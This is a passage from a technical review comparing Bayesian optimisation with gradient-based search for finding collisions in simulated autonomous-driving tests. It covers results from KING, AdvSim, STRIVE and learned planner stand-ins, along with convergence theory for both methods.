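BO's settings also suggest that the model guided the search poorly. Hanselmann and colleagues tuned the exploration multiplier κ between 0.1 and 10, and chose 5 for one car, 10 for two cars and 0.1 for four. At 10, the search mostly samples where the model is most uncertain, while at 0.1 uncertainty has almost no effect. If the uncertainty estimates had been useful, the best value would probably not have jumped from one end of the range to the other.

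Gradients alone were not enough to beat random search. With four cars, random search found collisions on 68.75% of routes and the motion gradient on 78.75%. When Hanselmann and colleagues replaced their usual optimiser with L-BFGS, which needs several simulations for each step, the gradient search dropped to 65%. The score mattered just as much. It penalised other cars for leaving the road and for getting too close to each other. With both penalties removed, the gradient search succeeded on 60% of routes, and with only one it succeeded on 57.5% or 66.25%, depending on which was kept. All these versions did worse than random search, so a tester with a good gradient and a poor score could easily conclude that gradients don't help.

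A collision is also less useful to an engineer if no driver could have avoided it. With four cars, the rule-based driver could avoid about three-quarters of the collisions found with the motion gradient. Hanselmann and colleagues gave no such figure for BO, so the gap between the two methods in avoidable collisions could be larger or smaller than the gap in total collisions shown in the table.

### Recorded traffic around a complete driving system

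BO did best of the search methods compared in *AdvSim*, by Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021). They started from real traffic recorded in North American cities, changed the movement of one nearby vehicle, and simulated what the tested car's laser scanner would have measured. The comparison used P3, a driving system that plans a path from laser scans.

The search could shift the other vehicle's starting position by up to 5 metres along each axis and change its initial speed and heading. It then chose the vehicle's acceleration and change in curvature at each time step. Wang and colleagues call this a low-dimensional space but do not say how many parameters it has.

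| Search | Scenes with a collision | Runs of the driving system | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original traffic) | 8.5% | – | – |
| Bayesian optimisation | 28.5% | 75 | 0.06 |
| Genetic algorithm | 23.3% | 1,600 | 1.33 |
| NES (estimated gradient) | 19.1% | 400 | 0.33 |
| SimBA | 14.7% | 100 | 0.08 |
| Bandit-TD (estimated gradient) | 14.6% | 100 | 0.08 |

BO used a GP with an upper confidence bound, the counterpart of the lower confidence bound for a search that maximises its score, and spent 20 of its 75 runs on initial tests. The genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, came second with 21 times as many runs. The validation set had 409 scenes, and with that number a gap of five points between the two is borderline evidence that BO finds more collisions. The evidence that it needs fewer runs is much stronger. (Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues report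 a collision rate of 32.0% for BO on the same system.)

None of the methods compared with BO used true gradients. NES and Bandit-TD estimate the gradient from the scores of several nearby tests, which uses up runs quickly. NES took ten samples per gradient step and completed only 20 steps in its 400 runs. BO beat these methods, but the result doesn't show how it would have done against search using gradients from backpropagation.

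Wang and colleagues attribute BO's success to the small number of parameters and to a score that did not change smoothly. Their own method caused some of this roughness. To keep the traffic realistic, they sampled 200,000 possible trajectories for the chosen vehicle, removed those that left the road or collided with recorded traffic, and replaced every trajectory the search proposed with the closest one that remained. A small change to the parameters therefore has no effect unless it makes a different trajectory the closest, in which case the effect is sudden. The exact derivative of such a score is zero almost everywhere, so true gradients would have failed too unless Wang and colleagues had changed the replacement step. A GP can average over small jumps in the score and still pick up the broader trend.

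The tests were also open-loop. P3 received one second of laser data and planned the next five seconds, and the simulation then moved the car along that plan without letting it react. A real car would update its plan many times in five seconds and might avoid some of these collisions. But Wang and colleagues removed all trajectories that would have hit the path of the recorded human driver, so each scene had at least one safe way through. All the search methods faced the same conditions, but nobody knows whether they would rank the same in closed-loop tests.

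Changing more vehicles at once didn't help much. BO's collision rate rose from 32.0% with one vehicle to 33.5% with two, then fell steadily to 26.9% with five. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because they had too few sampled trajectories to choose from. The extra parameters would also make the search harder for a model with only 75 results to learn from.

### Lining up the rivals

Hanselmann and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both compared BO with Bandit-TD, which estimates gradients, and BO found about twice as many collisions in each study (65.0% against 29.6%, and 28.5% against 14.6%). This agreement removes much of the contradiction between the three studies. Of the gradient-based searches they tested, only those that used backpropagation beat BO.

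BO found nearly twice as many collisions as SimBA, a simple search, in the recorded traffic, but almost exactly the same number in KING. One likely reason is the difference in the number of parameters, since Wang and colleagues call the space for the recorded traffic low-dimensional, while KING has 160 or more parameters.

The results on painted patterns fall in between, with BO close to GradOpt at 4 and 7 parameters and well behind at 28 and 35. The gap doesn't always grow with the number of parameters, though. In the KING results, the motion gradient led BO by 22.5 percentage points with one car, 13.75 with two and 15 with four. Adding a car adds parameters, but it also gives the search another vehicle that may already be in a good position for a collision, and that can leave the road or hit its neighbours. Painting more rectangles has no such side effects, so the comparison by Yang and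 colleagues is the cleaner test of parameter count.

### Two halves of the same gradient

GradOpt differentiates the controller but not the motion, while the best version of KING differentiates the motion but not the controller. Both beat Bayesian optimisation, but neither would have worked with only the gradients the other uses, so a tester can't assume that whichever is easier to obtain will work.

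Paint on the road can change the car's motion only through its camera and controller, so a motion gradient that left out the controller would be zero for every rectangle. GradOpt has to differentiate the controller because its parameters enter the simulation there. In KING, the parameters are the other cars' commands, which change those cars' positions directly through the motion model. The tested car's observations change only after another car has moved, so a controller gradient that left out the motion model would have no connection to those commands.

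Each method replaces the missing half with a rough assumption. GradOpt assumes that a larger steering error will take the car further off its path. KING assumes that the tested car will drive much as it did in the previous run. Both assumptions are reasonable for the small changes made in one gradient step. In the earlier example of a car following another for three seconds, leaving out the controller gave a gradient with the right signs but the wrong sizes.

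The assumptions would not hold for a system that reacts strongly to other cars. If the tested car brakes hard as soon as another car edges towards it, moving that other car closer to the tested car's previous path may increase the distance between them. A search with both gradients could reveal this before the next run, while KING's best version would reveal it only afterwards.

### Simulator runs and computing time

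A method that needs few simulator runs can still take a long time if it does a lot of computing between them. The three studies measured runs and time differently.

Yang and colleagues reported both simulator runs and computing time. GradOpt used 16 times fewer simulator runs than BO but only about 3 to 10 times less computing time, because its 1,000 gradient steps also take time. These totals are for finished searches, so they don't show how good BO's best pattern was after 61 runs, or whether BO had stopped improving long before run 1,000.

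Hanselmann and colleagues fixed the computing time and let the number of runs vary. The motion gradient found more collisions than BO in the same time and with fewer iterations (95 against 104). BO was at a slight disadvantage because the simulation was very fast. BO's model and choice of tests added about 0.35 seconds to each 1.38-second run. If one run took a minute, that delay would hardly matter, while the backward pass would probably slow down along with the simulation. BO could then make about 38% more runs than the motion-gradient search in the same time. This would probably not have changed the result, since random search made 25% more runs than BO and found only four more collisions.

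In the study by Wang and colleagues, the methods rank in the same order on both measures. Each run of the driving system took about three seconds, regardless of the method.

Comparing searches by their number of runs makes sense only if the runs take place in the same simulator. *SimFusion* (November 2026) compared searches in simulators of different accuracy, testing automated driving systems that included the open-source software Autoware. The search that used only the simple, fast simulator ran the most tests and found the fewest failures. A search assisted by a learned model ran about as many tests on average and found up to 12 times as many failures.

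### No newer comparison with true gradients

No driving study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run BO against a search with true gradients. Recent work compares BO with other black-box methods instead. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (2025) used BO to choose the goals of a simulated driver on a motorway. In 75 runs each, BO found more dangerous behaviour than random sampling, and the behaviour was about as varied. Awasthi and colleagues compared BO with a full grid, and Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues compared it with the cross-entropy method. Seyam and colleagues, who studied gradient-based search, calculated how much computation a gradient-free search would need but did not run one.

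The direct evidence therefore still comes from experiments on two neural networks, in 2020 and 2022. Neither experiment took a gradient through a full camera renderer. GradOpt drew flat shapes into existing images, and KING either used a simple top-down map or left out the observation.

*RADIUM* (2024) gives some idea of what might happen with a full renderer, although it covers robots more generally and does not test BO. It searches for failures, repairs the robot's controller, and compares methods by how often the repaired controller still fails. On problems without cameras, gradient-based methods did better than gradient-free ones. An existing gradient-based method lost this advantage when the gradient had to pass through a renderer, probably because objects can suddenly hide one another as they move, which makes the derivatives of the image unreliable.

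## Whether usable gradients exist for a real driving system

The gradient-based searches that beat BO in 2020 and 2022 tested neural networks whose weights the testers had access to, in simulators with simple vehicle physics. Engineers who prefer black-box search object that testers may be unable to look inside a production system, and that some of its parts may have no derivatives. Even where derivatives exist, following them may not help find failures.

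### Testers without the weights

A carmaker that buys driving software from a supplier may receive only a compiled program, and an outside assessor may only be allowed to run it. Neither can then backpropagate through the controller, but both can still use BO. They can also use the motion gradient, as KING's best version did, unless the scenario parameters affect the car only through its sensors, as painted patterns do.

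A tester can also learn to imitate the planner without access to its internals, as Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) did in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. Their method, STRIVE, uses a neural network that has learned from recorded traffic how vehicles move. The network turns a short list of numbers for each vehicle, including the tested car, into a path for the next six seconds. In each round, the search runs the real planner as a black box and adjusts the tested car's numbers to bring the network's predicted path closer to the one the planner drove. It also backpropagates through the network, which stands in for the planner, to find how to change the other vehicles' numbers so that one of them moves closer to the tested car's predicted path. A penalty on improbable numbers keeps the traffic realistic.

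Rempe and colleagues tested STRIVE on a rule-based planner, using fewer than 500 recorded scenes picked as likely to produce a collision. The planner crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and in 27.4% after the search. For 86.8% of the new crashes, a second optimisation found a path that would have avoided the collision. The stand-in's predicted position was off by 1.23 metres, less than a third of the car's length. Estimating gradients by finite differences would have taken about 40 times as long, or several hours per scenario. A tester can therefore get useful gradients for a planner without access to its internal workings. But this planner was easy to make crash because it could not change lanes, and Rempe and colleagues did not compare STRIVE with BO.

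The more recent *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) also treats the planner as a black box. A generative model steers one hostile car towards dangerous behaviour, while the independent planner drives the tested car and reacts.

### Rules, solvers and renderers

Having the source code doesn't guarantee a useful derivative. Suppose a rule makes the car brake at 5 m/s² when the gap is below 20 metres and hold its speed otherwise. Braking is constant on each side of the threshold, so its derivative with respect to the gap is zero there and does not exist at the threshold. In 2021, Rempe and colleagues described rule-based planners as still the norm in practical systems.

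Even a differentiable simulator provides only limited gradients. *Waymax* (2023) introduced a simulator, built on recorded traffic, that can pass derivatives through the entire simulation. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool, 2024) identifies which of those derivatives are useful. The derivatives of later vehicle positions with respect to traffic lights and the road map are all zero, because the motion model uses neither. Collisions and driving off the road are yes-or-no results, so they provide no gradient to follow. The remaining useful derivative is that of each vehicle's position with respect to its steering and acceleration, called the motion gradient.

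Even that needed repairs. Nachkov and colleagues added a small constant under a square root in the bicycle model, because the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. They also replaced the formula that resets the heading angle after a full turn. They used the gradients to train a driving controller, as did *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (2025).

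Some planners, like the MPC planner in the highway tests, solve an optimisation problem. The best plan satisfies known equations, and differentiating those equations gives the derivative of the plan without going through the solver's steps. This assumes that the solver finishes, but a solver in a moving car has only a fraction of a second and may stop early. The derivative then belongs to a slightly different plan from the one the car follows.

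Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this error on a simulated chain of masses and springs in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*. With very stiff springs and only one to ten solver rounds, the derivative from the equations was nearly at right angles to the true one. They also tested both derivatives in a fitting task with softer springs. When the same unfinished solver had produced the data to fit, the wrong derivative did clearly worse than the true one after one solver round, but about as well from two rounds on. When the data came from a solver that had finished, the true derivative did better every time up to four rounds. The error therefore may or may not harm a search against an MPC planner. And if the solver finds no valid plan, as in one of the two failure types on the highway, there is no solution to differentiate.

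Camera renderers are a bigger obstacle, because they produce everything the car sees. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) estimated how often two image-based controllers fail in a simple racing game. The renderer supplied no gradients, so they fitted a GP to the results of simulations, using 24 parameters that described the track's shape, and used the slope of the GP. BO uses the same kind of model, so these slopes contain no information that BO would lack.

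The gradients seem to have helped little. Switching from a method without gradients to one that used them reduced the relative squared error of the estimated failure rate from 1.02 to 0.90 for one controller and from 0.82 to 0.78 for the other. Adding a neural network that reshapes the parameter space reduced the errors to 0.23 and 0.12.

### A stand-in made from the planner's own network

The stand-in that Seyam and colleagues used to avoid the renderer keeps each planner's planning head, the part of the network that turns internal features into a path, with its weights frozen. In front of the head, an adapter computes the features from the true positions of the surrounding vehicles, the map and the car's own state. The adapter has 0.83 million weights, while the full planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, have 86 and 92 million. Seyam and colleagues ran each planner on recorded drives,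 stored its features and chosen path, and trained the adapter to reproduce both.

Skipping the cameras makes sense only if the crashes come from bad planning rather than missed objects. Seyam and colleagues checked this on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with photorealistic images. In about 96% of each planner's collisions, the planner had detected the other car. The stand-in cannot reproduce the other 4%, a share that could be larger in fog or for pedestrians.

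They then compared the stand-ins with the real planners on 5,119 recorded samples. The stand-in for SparseDrive deviated from the real planner by 0.620 metres, about as much as the planner deviated from the human driver (0.609 metres). For DiffusionDrive, the figures were 0.643 and 0.575 metres. Predicting collisions is a harder test. When the stand-in predicted a collision, the real planner's path also led to one in 60% of cases for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive, compared with fewer than 2% of all samples. The stand-ins missed 43% of the real planner's collisions for SparseDrive and 46% for DiffusionDrive.

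A false alarm from the stand-in wastes one render, because the tester can check the scene on the real planner. A miss is worse, because nothing directs the search back to a scene that the stand-in handles safely, even if the real planner would fail there.

Rendering the 50 finished scenes took 70 GPU-hours per planner, on top of about 30 for the search. The estimate of 4,300 GPU-hours for a gradient-free search with the real planner assumes one render per candidate, which allows roughly 60 candidates per scene. Nobody has run that search, with BO or any other method, so we don't know whether 60 would be enough. The stand-in search allowed up to 2,400 gradient steps per starting scene, which suggests that a black-box search might need many more than 60 candidates.

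Seyam and colleagues then trained each planner further on its 50 scenes. Each scene included an escape path for the tested car, and they discarded the 15% of attacks for which no escape existed. On NeuroNCAP, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%, with little change in normal driving. Training on 50 scripted scenes with stationary and oncoming cars reduced the rates only to 17.9% and 34.3%. The escape paths explain part of this difference, because adding the same kind of path to the scripted scenes lowered DiffusionDrive's rate to 30.8%, which is still well above the 19.2% reached by training on attacks.

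Each planner improved most when trained on scenes found by attacking it. SparseDrive still improved to 15.7% when trained on DiffusionDrive's scenes, but DiffusionDrive reached only 30.8% with SparseDrive's scenes, no better than with scripted ones. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive included head-on approaches and sudden braking. The stand-ins evidently captured weaknesses specific to each planner, though a black-box search on the same stand-ins might have found them as well.

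This kind of stand-in requires the planner's weights and a record of its internal features, so it doesn't help an assessor or a supplier's customer, who would have to learn a stand-in from the planner's observed behaviour, as in STRIVE. The evidence also covers only two planners and attacks by one car at a time, with no pedestrians or cyclists.

### Where the slope is zero

A correct gradient can still fail to guide a search. In the cut-in example, the cars closed at 10 m/s and the tested car braked at 5 m/s² after half a second. Suppose the tester scores each run by the speed of impact. At gaps of 15 metres or more there is no impact, so the score and its slope are both zero. At 14.9 metres, the cars touch at 1 m/s. A search that starts at 20 metres has no slope to follow towards the smaller, more dangerous gaps. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning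 and Control* (2025) lists this problem as one of two basic obstacles to using simulator gradients in robotics. The other is errors in the gradient when objects do touch.

Car testers can avoid most of this. A margin based on distance has a slope of 1 at every gap, and a test can end at the first impact, so the physics of the crash hardly matters. Tyres are an exception, because one that starts to slide on ice can abruptly change the car's motion before any crash. The simplest bicycle models leave out tyre sliding.

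The controller can also fail to react. If it ignores a car in the next lane until that car crosses the line, the controller gradient is zero while the car drifts towards the line. A tester looking for the drift that causes the hardest braking can't use that gradient to choose which drift to try next. BO would also get identical scores in this case, but it would still try untested settings because its predictions for them are uncertain.

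Adding noise can help with flat regions. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) studied this in simple systems, such as a ball thrown at a wall. With noise in the throw, some balls land outside the flat region, and their results indicate how to adjust the throw. A search using gradients estimated from these results found the best throw, while one using the average of the exact gradients got stuck.

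### Where the planner switches manoeuvre

Jumps are more dangerous for a gradient search than flat regions, because the gradient can look reliable while pointing the wrong way. Suppose the gap can be anything from 16 to 40 metres. Up to 20 metres the planner brakes, and the margin is the gap minus 15. Above 20 metres it changes lanes, which needs 6 metres more room, so the margin is the gap minus 21. Failures occur only between 20 and 21 metres. The slope is 1 everywhere except at the switch, so gradient descent starting from 19 metres shrinks the gap and stops at 16, where the margin is 1. It misses the failures that begin one metre above its starting point.

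Averaging exact gradients over noise doesn't fix this. If the gap varies randomly around 19 metres with a standard deviation of 1, every sampled gradient is still 1, and so is their average. But the average margin itself falls as the gap grows, because more of the runs end up beyond 20 metres, where the margin drops by 6. Its true slope is

1 − 6 × 0.242 ≈ −0.45,

where 0.242 is the probability density of the gap at 20 metres. The exact gradients agree perfectly with each other and have the wrong sign.

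Suh and colleagues prove that exact gradients can be biased in this way at jumps, while an estimate from the scores alone remains correct on average. But in this example, a tester would need about 170 runs before the estimated slope was two standard errors below zero. A single test at 20.5 metres would have found the failure. Gradient descent would also have found it from any starting gap above 20 metres, if its steps were small enough.

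Replacing the jump with a steep but continuous slope would correct the average only over many samples. If the planner blended the two manoeuvres over one centimetre, the slope there would be about −600, but only 0.24% of the samples would fall in that centimetre, and a batch of 100 would miss it 78% of the time. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

Their remedy is to combine both kinds of gradient,

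α × (average exact gradient) + (1 − α) × (estimate from scores),

with α between 0 and 1. The method chooses α to keep the noise low, and reduces it if the two gradients disagree by too much. In a test where one block pushed another, exact gradients did better when the contact was soft, and estimates from scores did better when it was 100 times stiffer. The combination matched the better of the two.

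In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments and found that the combined method needed many samples and separate tuning for each task. On standard robot control tasks, weighting the two gradients by how noisy each was at each time step was enough, with no check for jumps. This may not be enough for driving, because a rule-based planner can have a switch for every rule. Neural planners can have switches too. For example, DiffusionDrive scores several possible paths and follows the best one, and Seyam and colleagues had to soften this choice in their stand-in before gradients could pass through it.

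### Long closed-loop runs

The gradient of a closed-loop run contains a product of one matrix per time step. If these matrices typically stretch some direction, the gradient can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and if they shrink every direction, it vanishes (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Gradients are Not All You Need*).

The car-following example can do either. With the controller used earlier, a = 0.1(g − 20) + 0.5r, a disturbance shrinks by about 23% per second, and after a minute almost nothing is left. If the controller reacts more strongly to the gap and less to the relative speed, with a = 0.3(g − 20) + 0.2r, the car overcorrects, and the disturbance swings back and forth and grows by about 5% per second, or 17-fold in a minute. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing the start by a few centimetres, but it is of little use for a change of several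 metres, because the brakes would reach their limit long before the gap changed 17 times as much.

Metz and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated four-legged robot. Over a few steps, the robot's score changed smoothly with the controller's settings, but over many steps it became jagged. Averaging over random runs made the score smooth again, but the variance of the exact gradients grew exponentially with the length of the run. Gradients estimated from scores avoid this growth because they don't require multiplying the matrices, but Metz and colleagues note that these estimates do poorly when there are many parameters.

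The problem persists in robotics. *∇Mimic* (2026) reports that exploding gradients stopped every attempt to train a simulated humanoid with an established gradient method. In three closely monitored runs, a single sample had a gradient more than two billion times the median.

Gradients can also be inaccurate without growing. When Shu and colleagues simulated their chain at lower numerical precision, the score after 80 steps changed by about 0.02%, but the gradient's direction changed by about 38 degrees, which a check on its size would not have caught.

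Gradients should be less of a problem for cars than for walking robots, which hit the ground repeatedly. In another experiment by Shu and colleagues, the spread of the gradients grew about 70-fold when the chain bounced repeatedly between two walls, but hardly at all when it bounced once. Leaving out the controller also helps, because it removes the feedback that makes the gradient explode or vanish. Without the controller, the effect of early braking on the final gap in the car-following example grows only in proportion to the time left. This may be why KING's motion gradient worked over 80 steps, while the controller gradient sometimes became so large that Hanselmann and colleagues had to limit it.

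Another remedy is to cut the chain, as Nachkov and colleagues did by stopping the gradient from passing through the vehicle states from one step to the next. This suits their training method, which compares the car's position with a human driver's at every step. In a search for failures, the margin often depends on a single moment, such as the closest approach. Cutting the chain at every step would leave a gradient only for the last action before that moment, so the search could not use gradients to find a crash caused by braking five seconds earlier. A tester could instead keep a few seconds of the chain, if the relevant actions fall within that time.

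### Low points without a failure

Descent can also stop at a near miss, so testers usually restart it from somewhere else. STRIVE starts from hundreds of different recorded scenes, and Seyam and colleagues also restarted many times within each scene. Restarts add computation, which offsets some of the advantage of using gradients. Suppose one descent in ten ends in a failure, each takes 40 steps, and each step takes as much computation as 2.5 ordinary runs. The search then needs the equivalent of 1,000 runs on average to find its first failure. Random sampling would need fewer if more than one test in 1,000 fails. For a system that fails in one test in 100,000, descent would need a hundredth of the computation of random sampling, provided that one descent in ten still succeeded. A tester can't know this success rate in advance, but a few dozen descents are enough for a rough estimate.

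## How the number of scenario parameters changes the comparison

Restarts increase the computation that gradient-based search needs, but extra scenario parameters add little computation to a backward pass. For Bayesian optimisation, each new parameter enlarges the space that the model has to cover.

### Why more parameters slow BO down

Suppose every parameter runs from 0 to 1 and the GP has a length-scale of 0.5 in each. The average squared distance between two random settings of d parameters is d/6, so the correlation at a typical distance is exp(−d/3). Suppose also that a test is informative about settings within 0.25 of it in every parameter. That region covers at most half of each parameter's range, and so at most 0.5ᵈ of the whole space.

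| Parameters | Typical correlation between two tests | Share of the space one test informs | Random settings within 5% of a limit in at least one parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 65% |
| 35 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 97% |
| 160 | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | almost 100% |

With 160 parameters, the model treats almost any two tests as unrelated. Its uncertainty is therefore close to the maximum nearly everywhere, and an acquisition function that rewards uncertainty keeps exploring. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of BO's poor record on large problems to this over-exploration. The search also drifts to the limits of the parameter ranges, where the model is less certain because there are tests on only one side. This is why, in the cut-in example, the model was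 less certain about gaps of 5 and 45 metres than about 25.

The length-scales are also harder to fit. If the software starts from a short length-scale, the correlations are so close to zero that slightly changing the length-scale has no measurable effect on the fit. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that the fitting procedure can then leave the length-scale at its starting value.

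There may also be too few tests to fit a separate length-scale for each parameter. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson point out in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) that the fit depends on the length-scales only through the distances between pairs of tests. Ten tests make 45 pairs, so with more than 45 parameters, some changes to the length-scales leave the fit unchanged but alter the predictions for new settings.

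### What the convergence theorems say

Let J\* be the lowest margin in the range and xₜ the t-th test. The regret after T tests is

R_T = Σₜ ( J(xₜ) − J\* ).

The best test so far is at most R_T/T above J\*. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved that if the margin really is a draw from the GP, a search using confidence bounds has, with high probability,

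R_T = O\*( √(d·T·γ_T) ), with γ_T = O( (log T)^(d+1) ) for the squared-exponential kernel.

Here γ_T is the most information that T tests can give about the margin, and O\* omits constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With realistic budgets, the bound still rises steeply with the number of parameters d, although Srinivas and colleagues call the dependence on dimension weak because d appears mainly as a power of log T. Leaving out constants and the factor d, the bound on the average regret is √((log T)^(d+1)/T). This stays below 1 after about 93 tests with two parameters, but only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ with ten.

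An upper bound can be far too pessimistic, but there are also lower bounds that no method can beat using noisy margins alone. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, considered all functions whose norm is below a fixed limit. For the hardest of them, getting within ε of the optimum takes a number of tests of at least order

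(1/ε²)·(log 1/ε)^(d/2) for the squared-exponential kernel, and

(1/ε)^(2 + d/ν) for the Matérn kernel.

The Matérn kernel allows rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel does, and a larger ν means a smoother function. With ν = 2.5 and ten parameters, getting ten times closer to the optimum takes a million times as many tests. For the squared-exponential kernel with d parameters, the exponent is d/2 in the lower bound and 2d in the upper bound that Scarlett and colleagues quote for the same setting, so it grows in proportion to d in both.

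Many driving simulations have no noise, which makes the search easier. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011) shows that a modified form of expected improvement approaches the optimum at a rate of about n^(−ν/d) after n tests, where d is the number of scenario parameters and ν is the smoothness of the kernel. When d is four times ν, getting ten times closer takes about 10,000 times as many tests. For the smoother squared-exponential kernel, *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) proves that the total regret stays bounded when there is no noise.

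For noisy results, *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) removes the dimension d from the power of the logarithm in the regret bound by Srinivas and colleagues. But the hidden constants still depend on d, and Iwazaki doesn't claim to improve how regret grows with dimension.

### Why gradient descent's rate does not settle the matter

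The standard result for gradient descent doesn't contain d at all. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. A step of 1/L times the gradient then lowers the margin by at least |gradient|²/(2L). While the gradient is longer than ε, each step removes at least ε²/(2L), and the search can't descend further than the difference Δ between its starting margin and the lowest one. It therefore reaches a nearly flat point, with a gradient no longer than ε, in at most

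2LΔ/ε²

steps. With Δ = 20, L = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that is 400 steps, whether there are 4 parameters or 640. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor without further assumptions about the function.

In practice, L and Δ may grow as a tester adds parameters. The rate is also measured in steps rather than simulator runs, so with finite differences the number of runs still grows with d.

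A more serious limitation is that a point with zero gradient may be a near miss or a perfectly safe setting. Suppose the margin is 0.05 everywhere except in one cone-shaped dip with a radius of 0.1, where it falls to −0.05. The slope never exceeds 1, so the function is Lipschitz. The dip fits into one of 5ᵈ cells, each 0.2 wide in every one of the d parameters. Every test outside the dip returns a margin of 0.05 and a gradient of zero, so in the worst case both BO and gradient search have to test every cell. That takes 25 tests with two parameters and 9,765,625 with ten.

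Even when the function being minimised is smooth, the number of tests needed can grow exponentially with the number of scenario parameters, d. Carmon and colleagues cite a result by Nemirovski and Yudin for functions whose first p derivatives are all Lipschitz. In the worst case, getting within ε of the lowest value takes at least on the order of (1/ε)^(d/p) tests, even if each test returns every derivative.

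The theorems therefore cover different tasks, since BO's bounds are for finding the lowest margin in the whole range and gradient descent's is for finding any flat point. Real driving problems can also be much easier than the worst case. In KING, random search found a collision in two-thirds of the scenarios with 160 to 640 parameters, which would be almost impossible if failures were single narrow dips.

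### Trust regions and longer length-scales

Eriksson and colleagues propose TuRBO, which fits a GP within a trust region, a box around the best test so far, rather than over the whole range. It chooses the next tests inside this box. It doubles the box's side length after several improvements in a row and halves it after several failures to improve. Once the box is smaller than a set minimum, TuRBO discards it and starts another elsewhere.

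The box is longer in the parameters that matter less. For a base length L and length-scales λᵢ, the side in parameter i is

Lᵢ = λᵢ·L / (λ₁·λ₂·…·λ_d)^(1/d).

With length-scales of 0.4 and 0.1, the sides are 2L and 0.5L, so the area is still L². TuRBO can also search several boxes at once. It then draws one possible function from each box's GP and runs the test with the lowest value across these functions, so the more promising boxes get more tests.

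On a robot-pushing problem with 14 parameters, TuRBO averaged a reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 tests, while an earlier BO method for large problems reached a median of 8.3 after 30,000 tests. TuRBO also did best on a 60-parameter route-planning problem, but only after a few thousand tests, whereas the driving comparisons gave BO between 75 and 1,000. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) criticises TuRBO for giving up data efficiency to gain robustness, and proposes a successor that keeps every result and shares information between regions.

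Another remedy keeps the model global and changes its assumptions. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) scaled the prior on the length-scales with the square root of the number of parameters, which cancels the growth in distances. If the length-scale is 0.5 for two parameters and grows at this rate, the typical correlation stays at 0.51 for any number of parameters. At 160 parameters, the length-scale is about 4.5 times the width of the range, so the model assumes that changing any one parameter has a small and nearly linear effect.

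*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this simple change made standard BO competitive on problems with more than 6,000 parameters, with budgets of about 1,000 tests. The paper also replaces the usual kernel with a linear one. It proves that an ordinary linear model always chooses a test with at least one parameter at its limit, so the new method first maps the settings onto a sphere. This method matched the best existing ones on six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters.

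Doumont and colleagues don't fully know why their method works. One possible explanation is that BO mostly picks tests close to earlier ones, where a straight-line approximation is good enough. This would make it a local search too. If gradients are available, they have a clear advantage at this size, because 1,000 margins can't determine 6,392 separate slopes. Doumont and colleagues did not compare their method with one that uses gradients.

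Tang and colleagues instead fit one length-scale for all parameters. This often worked better than fitting a separate length-scale for each parameter, even on functions whose true length-scales differed. Separate length-scales did better when the differences were large enough.

BO lost to the controller gradient and the motion gradient in studies from 2020 and 2022, before the √d prior was introduced. Some of BO's disadvantage at high parameter counts may therefore come from outdated settings. It is uncertain how much the new settings would help in driving, because a planner that switches manoeuvre at a threshold breaks their assumption of small, smooth effects.

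### Describing a scenario with fewer numbers

A tester can also avoid the problem by choosing fewer parameters. Specifying another car's acceleration at 80 moments takes 80 numbers, while a single braking manoeuvre takes only three: when the car starts braking, how hard and for how long. But a search over those three can't find a crash that requires the car to brake, speed up and brake again, as in the cruise-control attacks that Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues found with eight parameters.

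Some methods reduce the number of dimensions automatically by searching a random low-dimensional slice of the full parameter space. Ramezani and colleagues object that many points in the slice correspond to settings outside the permitted ranges. These methods move such points to the nearest limit, so they test the edges of the ranges too often. The right number of dimensions is also hard to choose without many trial runs.

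Gradient search can also use a shorter list of scenario parameters. If z is the short list and θ the full one, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to z as (dθ/dz)ᵀ times the gradient with respect to θ. Using the short list saves almost no computation, but it can rule out unrealistic, jerky driving.

### BO variants on control systems

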